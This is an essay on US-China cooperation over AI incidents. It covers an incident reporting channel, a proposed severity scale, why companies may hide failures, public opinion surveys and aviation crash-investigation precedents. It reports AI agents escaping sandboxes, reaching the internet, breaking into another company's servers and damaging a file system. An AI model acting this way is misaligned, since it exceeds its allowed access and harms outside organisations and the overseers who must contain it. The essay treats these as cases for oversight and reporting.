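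Such a line might have helped in July. In the five days between Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's admission, Washington could have told Beijing that unidentified agents were attacking an American company, that it was accusing nobody, and that it would like Chinese developers to check their own test runs. Moonshot and Z.ai could have checked their own computers, though they could not have vouched for strangers who had downloaded their models. Once OpenAI identified the source, Washington could have sent a second message to close the matter before anyone in Congress gave a speech blaming the wrong suspect.

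An incident channel works after the event, so it would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had finished with Hugging Face's servers a week before OpenAI knew they had been there. The channel could, however, have reduced the chance of governments adding their own mistake to the agents'. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the two sides also discussed early warnings of potential threats in New York, but the published sentence mentions only incidents.

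A more serious problem is that either government could use the other's admission against it. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had escaped, American officials could cite the message to argue for banning Chinese models. An American admission could end up in a Global Times editorial. The risk is probably greater for China, because American failures reach the press more often and an American notice might contain little that Beijing could not read in a newspaper. A government could also abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an AI agent's escape.

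Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up the channel, but he doubts they will use it well and expects it to do little to reduce competition. He seems to be right. Still, an unused channel takes almost no resources, so his objections are better reasons to design it carefully than to do without it.

### Proposals for making it work

Sun wants designated contact points, emergency procedures and a shared way of classifying incidents. Nuclear regulators already have something like the last of these, a seven-level scale that lets them tell one another quickly how bad an accident is. For AI, a much simpler scale might be enough. The one below is invented, but most of its examples are real:

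| Level | What happened | Example | When to send a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent breaks rules inside its sandbox | DeepSeek's agent that damaged a file system | In a summary twice a year |
| 2 | An agent gets out but enters nobody else's systems | OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May | At the next regular meeting |
| 3 | An agent breaks into another organisation | The attack on Hugging Face | Within a day of discovery |
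| 4 | People or vital services come to harm, or the other country could mistake the event for an attack | A boarding of the Chinese ship, had it gone ahead | At once, even if the facts are incomplete |

The two lower levels would do much to build a habit of reporting, because they would give officials something to send in quiet months and admitting a level 1 event is not very embarrassing.

Another scholar at Tsinghua has suggested exercises that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel. In a parallel exercise, each government works through the same invented incident on its own, and the two then compare when they would have sent a message and what it would have contained. Neither has to reveal how its real systems work. The Hugging Face reports would make good material because they are public in both languages.

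Companies are harder to bring into the channel. Harjani considers their absence a major gap, and Nikkei reported before the September talks that American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. If an engineer at OpenAI could call one at Moonshot, they might settle in ten minutes a question that would take diplomats two days. But on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models, and few company lawyers would now approve that call. A government testing centre such as CAISI could instead pass technical questions to a Chinese counterpart, if China named one.

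Brookings also asks who should take part. After the mismatch in Geneva, it would be sensible for both sides to send engineers and diplomats. They would need permanent posts, or the next change of administration could end this channel as the last one ended the Geneva talks. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw signs in September that both governments wanted arrangements more durable than a friendship between two presidents.

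Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use the meeting to name one duty office in each capital and set a date for a test message. Neither step requires them to agree on what superintelligence is.

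## Whether public narratives limit what governments can agree

In September 2026, Chinese state media attacked Dario Amodei's call to slow AI as a scheme to hold China back, while President Trump said that constraining AI would only help China. Before the month ended, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up the incident channel. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds this paradoxical at first glance but notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. The hostile stories may have had little effect, or they may have kept the agreement small.

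Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised the problem early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries fearful and less willing to share what they know. If the talk starts a real race, developers have a reason to skimp on safety. Others have taken up the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh as "Most dangerous fiction", alongside an article accusing American China hawks of manufacturing an arms race. According to the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), framing AI development as a race leads to "competitive deregulation at home and cautious, weak engagement abroad".

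None of this measures the effect of news stories. They could obstruct an agreement in at least three ways:

- Leaders may expect trouble at home if they trust a country that their media call dangerous.
- A company or government may hide a failure because the rival's press would exploit it.
- People who have learned to fear different things may demand different rules.

### Leaders who fear looking weak

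In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't because China won't. Few Americans are in a position to check the claim about China. Thompson has met many intelligent people in the AI industry who begin with "I'm not a China expert, but" and then defend a strategy that depends on that claim.

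Global Times made it look more certain than it was that China had rejected any cooperation on safety. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that some people drew this conclusion from the harsh official reaction to Amodei. The paper found scepticism, but not rejection, in the wider Chinese technology and policy community. Many people doubted Amodei's motives or thought his plan would not work. In conversation, some influential policy specialists were interested in slowing down as one response to the risks. Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to the idea, so these conversations don't show how common that interest is.

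The timing is better evidence. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, several Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave them some coverage, and the government issued no angry statements until September, when it replied to Amodei's essay, which also attacked the Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the official replies focused far more on how Americans describe China than on slowing down. An American senator who wants a joint slowdown would therefore do better to leave out the insults, though an opponent could still quote the editorials.

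It is less clear that hostile stories turn voters against cooperation. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this on 2,000 Americans in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All the participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read an argument for staying ahead of China, another read about the dangers of a race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read nothing more. Zhang and Dafoe then asked for views on two policies: investing more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and cooperating with China even if the United States gave up some advantages.

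People who had read about the dangers supported cooperation more than investment. The other groups, including those who had read the nationalist argument, supported the two policies about equally. Many respondents saw no conflict between them. This is mildly encouraging for diplomats, but participants read a short text only once, years before ChatGPT. Because the control group had also read about an arms race, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "race". It also doesn't show how Chinese readers would respond to similar arguments about America.

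Trump's conduct in September is also weak evidence for a backlash. He agreed to the dialogue and the channel, and after the summit he still said he intended to outpace China. A president with his record of hostile talk may find it easier than most to sign something with Beijing, and a phone line requires few concessions. A slowdown would be a harder test, but neither government wanted one, so public opinion is unlikely to have prevented it. Before the talks Trump wrote that he wished to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same.

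### When publicity makes silence pay

Hiding a failure can be rational even for a company that cares about safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents escape from a sandbox without harming anyone. If the company announces the escape, it gains $5 million because other developers warn it about similar faults and its regulator treats it more gently, but it also loses customers. If it says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that the story comes out anyway, in which case it loses the same customers and another $10 million for having hidden the escape. On average, the company does better by saying nothing if losing those customers would cost it more than $8.75 million.

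With mild coverage, the publicity costs the company $4 million. Disclosure then leaves it $1 million better off, while silence costs it $2.8 million on average (20 percent of $14 million). If newspapers in a rival country seize on the story, the publicity costs $14 million instead. Disclosure then loses the company $9 million, but silence loses it only $4.8 million on average, so it keeps quiet. It would do this even if its warning would have saved other developers $30 million, because it would receive none of those savings.

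| Situation | Result of reporting | Average result of silence | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild coverage | +$1 million | −$2.8 million | Reporting |
| Hostile coverage | −$9 million | −$4.8 million | Silence |
| Hostile coverage, 60 percent chance of exposure | −$9 million | −$14.4 million | Reporting |
| Hostile coverage, but a confidential report with a 10 percent chance of leaking | +$3.6 million | −$4.8 million | Reporting |

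The last two rows contain possible remedies that don't depend on gentler press coverage. Outside investigators and protected whistleblowers make failures more likely to be exposed, and a confidential channel makes reporting them less risky.

Several of the 2026 cases fit this reasoning. OpenAI quickly admitted the attack on Hugging Face, an outside company, but apparently said nothing publicly until August about the earlier escapes, which had no outside victim. DeepSeek's researchers and the team behind Alibaba's ROME agent disclosed misbehaviour in technical papers, where publicity was unlikely to do them much harm.

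But these cases don't show that anyone feared the rival country's press. OpenAI had American customers and prosecutors to worry about. Baidu's stranded passengers were Chinese, as were the regulators who could stop its service. A company that told its own public about a failure but hid it from foreigners would be much better evidence. The two Chinese teams came closer to doing the opposite, since they published in English.

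Governments could risk far more than lost sales by admitting an AI failure. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese security institute, warns that other countries may increasingly see AI failures as hostile acts, because malfunctions and deliberate attacks can look alike. A government that admits its AI caused a blackout abroad may be inviting retaliation, but staying silent leaves the other side to guess whether the failure was deliberate, which may be worse. The essay also argues that treating every AI advance as a win or a loss makes cooperation on safety politically difficult when it is most needed.

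### Different fears, different rules

Chinese and Western publics want somewhat different things from AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, with about 2,000 each in China, the US, Germany and the UK. Agreement "that AI requires regulation" was strong in all seven countries, and highest in China, the UK and the US.

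The rest of the survey was an experiment. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so that they could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

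Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but too weakly to rule out chance. Germans and Britons preferred international rules, the Chinese preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

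So the Chinese public seems less attached to safety-first rules and less keen on international ones. That might hinder a treaty, but it would hardly hinder a message about an escaped AI agent. The phrase "international level" is also vague. Respondents could have pictured a United Nations agency, a group of allies or a deal with the rival country. The proposals mentioned neither country, and they covered the workplace, policing and warfare but not incident reporting.

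The sample has limits too. It came from a commercial online panel, Dynata, with quotas for age, gender and education, but these don't correct for other differences between people who rarely go online and those who fill in online surveys. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to say they preferred technology firms to "government authorities". Above all, the survey doesn't link respondents' fears to the news they follow. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about news sources only to catch inattentive respondents. They suggest that the Chinese and American answers reflect the two countries' lead in AI, since opinion on trade also tends to follow a country's competitive position, but media coverage could have produced the same pattern.

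The publics look closer together on military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses an online survey that Ipsos ran for the study in January 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, the United States and six European countries. The survey described six military uses of AI, from advice on tasks that harm nobody to weapons that kill without human control. Those weapons had the least support in every country, so the reported understanding between Trump and Xi about keeping humans involved in military decisions seems unlikely to upset either public.

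To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let the military use it, perhaps because they thought their country had to have such a dangerous technology. So frightening news about AI in both countries would not necessarily produce a shared demand for restraint.

The evidence on public opinion is also lopsided. In the review by Biały and colleagues, 28.3 percent of the studies covered the United States and 8.4 percent covered China, while 10.4 percent compared several countries. Opinion pieces can easily fill the gap with generalisations. One from Australia's Lowy Institute, based on policy documents and conversations with 25 professionals, argues that the West talks about AI as a threat and China talks about it as a national mission. The contrast is partly true, since China's main AI plan includes the phrase "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation".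 But a government can promote and regulate an industry at the same time. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes China's AI regulations of the past four years as the most extensive and detailed in the world.

### How China changed its mind about climate

China eventually acted on climate change despite stories about a scheming West, which suggests that such stories can't block Chinese action for good. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how long Beijing resisted foreign pressure to cut emissions. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent, and parts of the country had rolling blackouts. Chinese negotiators argued that rich countries had caused the problem of climate change and should pay for it. Some commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), in which the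 West was using climate change to hold China back. Global Times made a similar accusation about AI safety when it wrote about Amodei.

Chan thinks the turning point was the National Assessment Report on Climate Change, which twelve Chinese government agencies worked on for four years and published in 2006. It found that warming already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply, partly through worse droughts. The conspiracy talk stopped after 2011, when clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan. Censors may have helped stop it, though Chan leaves this open. Either way, the public narrative seems to have followed the change in policy.

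Chan concludes that Chinese leaders will act on large AI risks once they see them as a danger to China rather than a foreign demand. They don't need to believe that superintelligence is near. A Chinese assessment of what runaway AI agents could do to Chinese banks and power stations would probably persuade them more than another American essay on AI risk.

The climate case is encouraging, but the change was slow. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao was still telling other countries that development came first for poorer nations. China had acknowledged the danger at home but was not yet willing to accept binding international commitments. Clean technology also had attractions that AI safety lacks. It reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas and gave Chinese factories products to export, whereas no comparable export industry exists for better sandboxes.

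A different AI risk, unemployment, is becoming a domestic priority in China. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that fear of unemployment has risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party is now also concerned about the public's anxiety itself. American diplomats might find Chinese officials more receptive on jobs than on AI agents that escape, though the Chinese government doesn't need foreign help to regulate its own labour market.

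### From public anger to Chinese rules

Chinese public debate can influence regulation directly. The best-documented example is the article on food-delivery riders in People magazine. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows its effects through the bureaucracy. The article, published in September 2020, built on years of surveys of riders by Chinese sociologists. State media then joined in the criticism, and a television anchor told the platforms to treat workers as "people, not machines". In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery companies to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set deadlines.

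Article 20 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, finished that December, protects workers whose shifts an algorithm assigns. It is an odd addition to a document mostly about controlling online content. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the magazine story and the outcry had led to Article 20. He adds that the internet regulator is especially sensitive to public anger because it also monitors and censors online discussion.

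Public outcry can lead to regulation quickly. A face-swapping app called Zao caused an uproar about privacy when it appeared in August 2019, and the regulator issued rules on faked video that November. Companies also influence regulation. In 2020 a research institute at Tencent, which owns WeChat, proposed replacing the sinister word "deepfake" with the neutral "deep synthesis", and regulators adopted the new term. The institute's report listed so many uses of the technology that the later rules covered far more than face-swapping, which may have been more than the institute wanted.

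Foreign ideas also enter Chinese policymaking. One expert advising on the algorithm rules pointed to New York City's public directory of algorithms used by its agencies. China then created its own registry, though it covers private companies and not the government. AI Frontiers suggests that Western essays on AI safety could reach Chinese regulators by the same path, through the technology writers who summarise them.

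Public anger worked against delivery companies in Sheehan's account, but the police were detaining strike leaders in the same period, and a story about an AI failure in a ministry or the army would not spread far. The China Media Project also warns that China's many regulations and promises should be judged against safety failures that remain unsolved. Both points matter for cooperation, since a country can adopt a good rule and still not enforce it. But the path from a magazine to Article 20 suggests that Chinese reporting on Chinese AI failures, such as the early stories about Baidu's stalled cars, may do more for safety than anything Western media publish about China.

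### Cooperation without trust

Officials can cooperate on AI safety even when their newspapers are unfriendly. Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and shares some of its methods with the other. Chinese and American specialists could compare tests for dangerous abilities without signing anything. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. Long technical conversations often reveal whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, which a public statement would not. He also opposes trading chips for promises on safety, because officials who make a promise only to get chips are unlikely to do the work well.

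Much of this can happen in private. State media can also change their line when policy changes. Qiushi published a warning about human survival two months after Global Times had dismissed Amodei's. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautions that some people may read the Qiushi essay as the journal's own view, and notes that it doesn't call for slowing down. Still, it gives Chinese officials an authoritative source to cite in meetings. Even Chen's hostile September article included the statement that no "winner" can escape AI's risks and that cooperation is the only way forward.

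A frightening event may matter more than years of commentary. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* compares Anthropic's model Mythos with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, even though American and Soviet newspapers had not become friendlier to each other. Governments started talking about AI again after Mythos. But a shock can also produce panic or retaliation, and nobody can choose how severe it will be.

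Bureaucracy can be an obstacle as well as mistrust. Asia Society argues that fragmented bureaucracies can waste moments of political goodwill, especially in the United States, where senior staff may change every four years. Unless some agency can test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' approval "produces a channel rather than a process". Fragmented bureaucracy explains the modest September agreement about as well as hostile headlines do. If both countries gave a capable agency the job and the talks still achieved nothing, that would suggest hostile headlines were the better explanation.

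### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a useful test because America and China have exchanged aircraft safety information even when relations between them were very bad. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

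The next morning China's aviation regulator became the first to ground the model. Nobody had yet established a cause, but both planes were new and both had crashed soon after take-off. The American regulator, the FAA, said it saw no basis for grounding the model. It grounded it on 13 March, after much of the world had followed China.

China's early decision to ground the plane protected its passengers from a real danger, but because the two countries were in a trade war, Americans could easily suspect, perhaps correctly, that Beijing wanted leverage over Boeing. Despite the trade war, the FAA then invited nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, to examine how it had approved the plane's flight controls. Their October 2019 report was critical of the FAA. The FAA cleared the plane to fly in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January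 2023. Politics and the pandemic may each explain part of the delay.

The crash investigation followed Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on international civil aviation. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the plane may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and the evidence. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. If the final report takes longer, the country leading the investigation should make a statement on each anniversary of the crash.

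In the Addis Ababa case, these rules let American investigators take part in, but not control, the inquiry into an American product. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France to be read and issued its preliminary report on time. The final report did not come out until December 2022, and the Americans complained publicly that Ethiopia had left out their comments on the crew's performance. Annex 13 did not cover the groundings, which each country decided for itself, so China could act before the investigators had found anything.

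### China Eastern Flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737-800 belonging to China Eastern, a state-owned airline, dived from cruising height into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. The plane was an older model without the 737 MAX's faulty software. Although relations between Washington and Beijing were poor, both countries at first followed the rules for investigating crashes. Because the plane was American-made, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the right to take part. Its investigators travelled to China despite pandemic restrictions, and its laboratory in Washington helped read the cockpit voice recorder. The Chinese authorities finished their preliminary report within 30 days but published only a summary.

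In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that, in the preliminary view of American officials, someone in the cockpit had deliberately put China Eastern Flight 5735 into its dive. China has still not published a final report, and its statements on the crash's anniversary in 2023 and 2024 gave no cause. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets a target date for the final report but no penalty for missing it.

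Under American law, the NTSB must keep its records of a foreign investigation closed only until the final report comes out or two years have passed, whichever happens first. The two years ended in March 2024, and the NTSB has since released data on the crash. Victims' relatives in China can now get some evidence from the US government that they can't get from the Chinese government.

Annex 13 secured access to the evidence in both cases, but it did not lead to a published report in Guangxi. Fear of the American press may explain the Chinese silence, but there could be other reasons. If the newspaper's sources were right, the report would have to blame an employee of a state airline, which would be embarrassing even if no foreigner read it. The leak still did harm, because it gave Chinese officials a reason to share less next time. Annex 13 forbids participants to reveal findings without the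 consent of the country leading the investigation, yet officials who had let Americans see the evidence could read an American conclusion in a newspaper within two months.

AI officials could borrow two of these arrangements. A country that finds a fault in a foreign model could invite its developer to help investigate, as Annex 13 provides for aircraft manufacturers. Under such a rule, Moonshot would have been invited to take part when Frontier Security reported on Kimi K3. Confidential reports could also become public after a fixed period. The company would avoid hostile headlines while the incident was fresh, but it could not count on the report staying secret.

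Deciding which government leads an investigation would be harder for an AI failure than for a plane crash. A plane crashes in one place, and everybody knows it has happened. The Hugging Face break-in involved computers at three companies, and for several days nobody knew whose agents were responsible. All three companies were under American jurisdiction, but if one had been Chinese, two governments could each have claimed the investigation.
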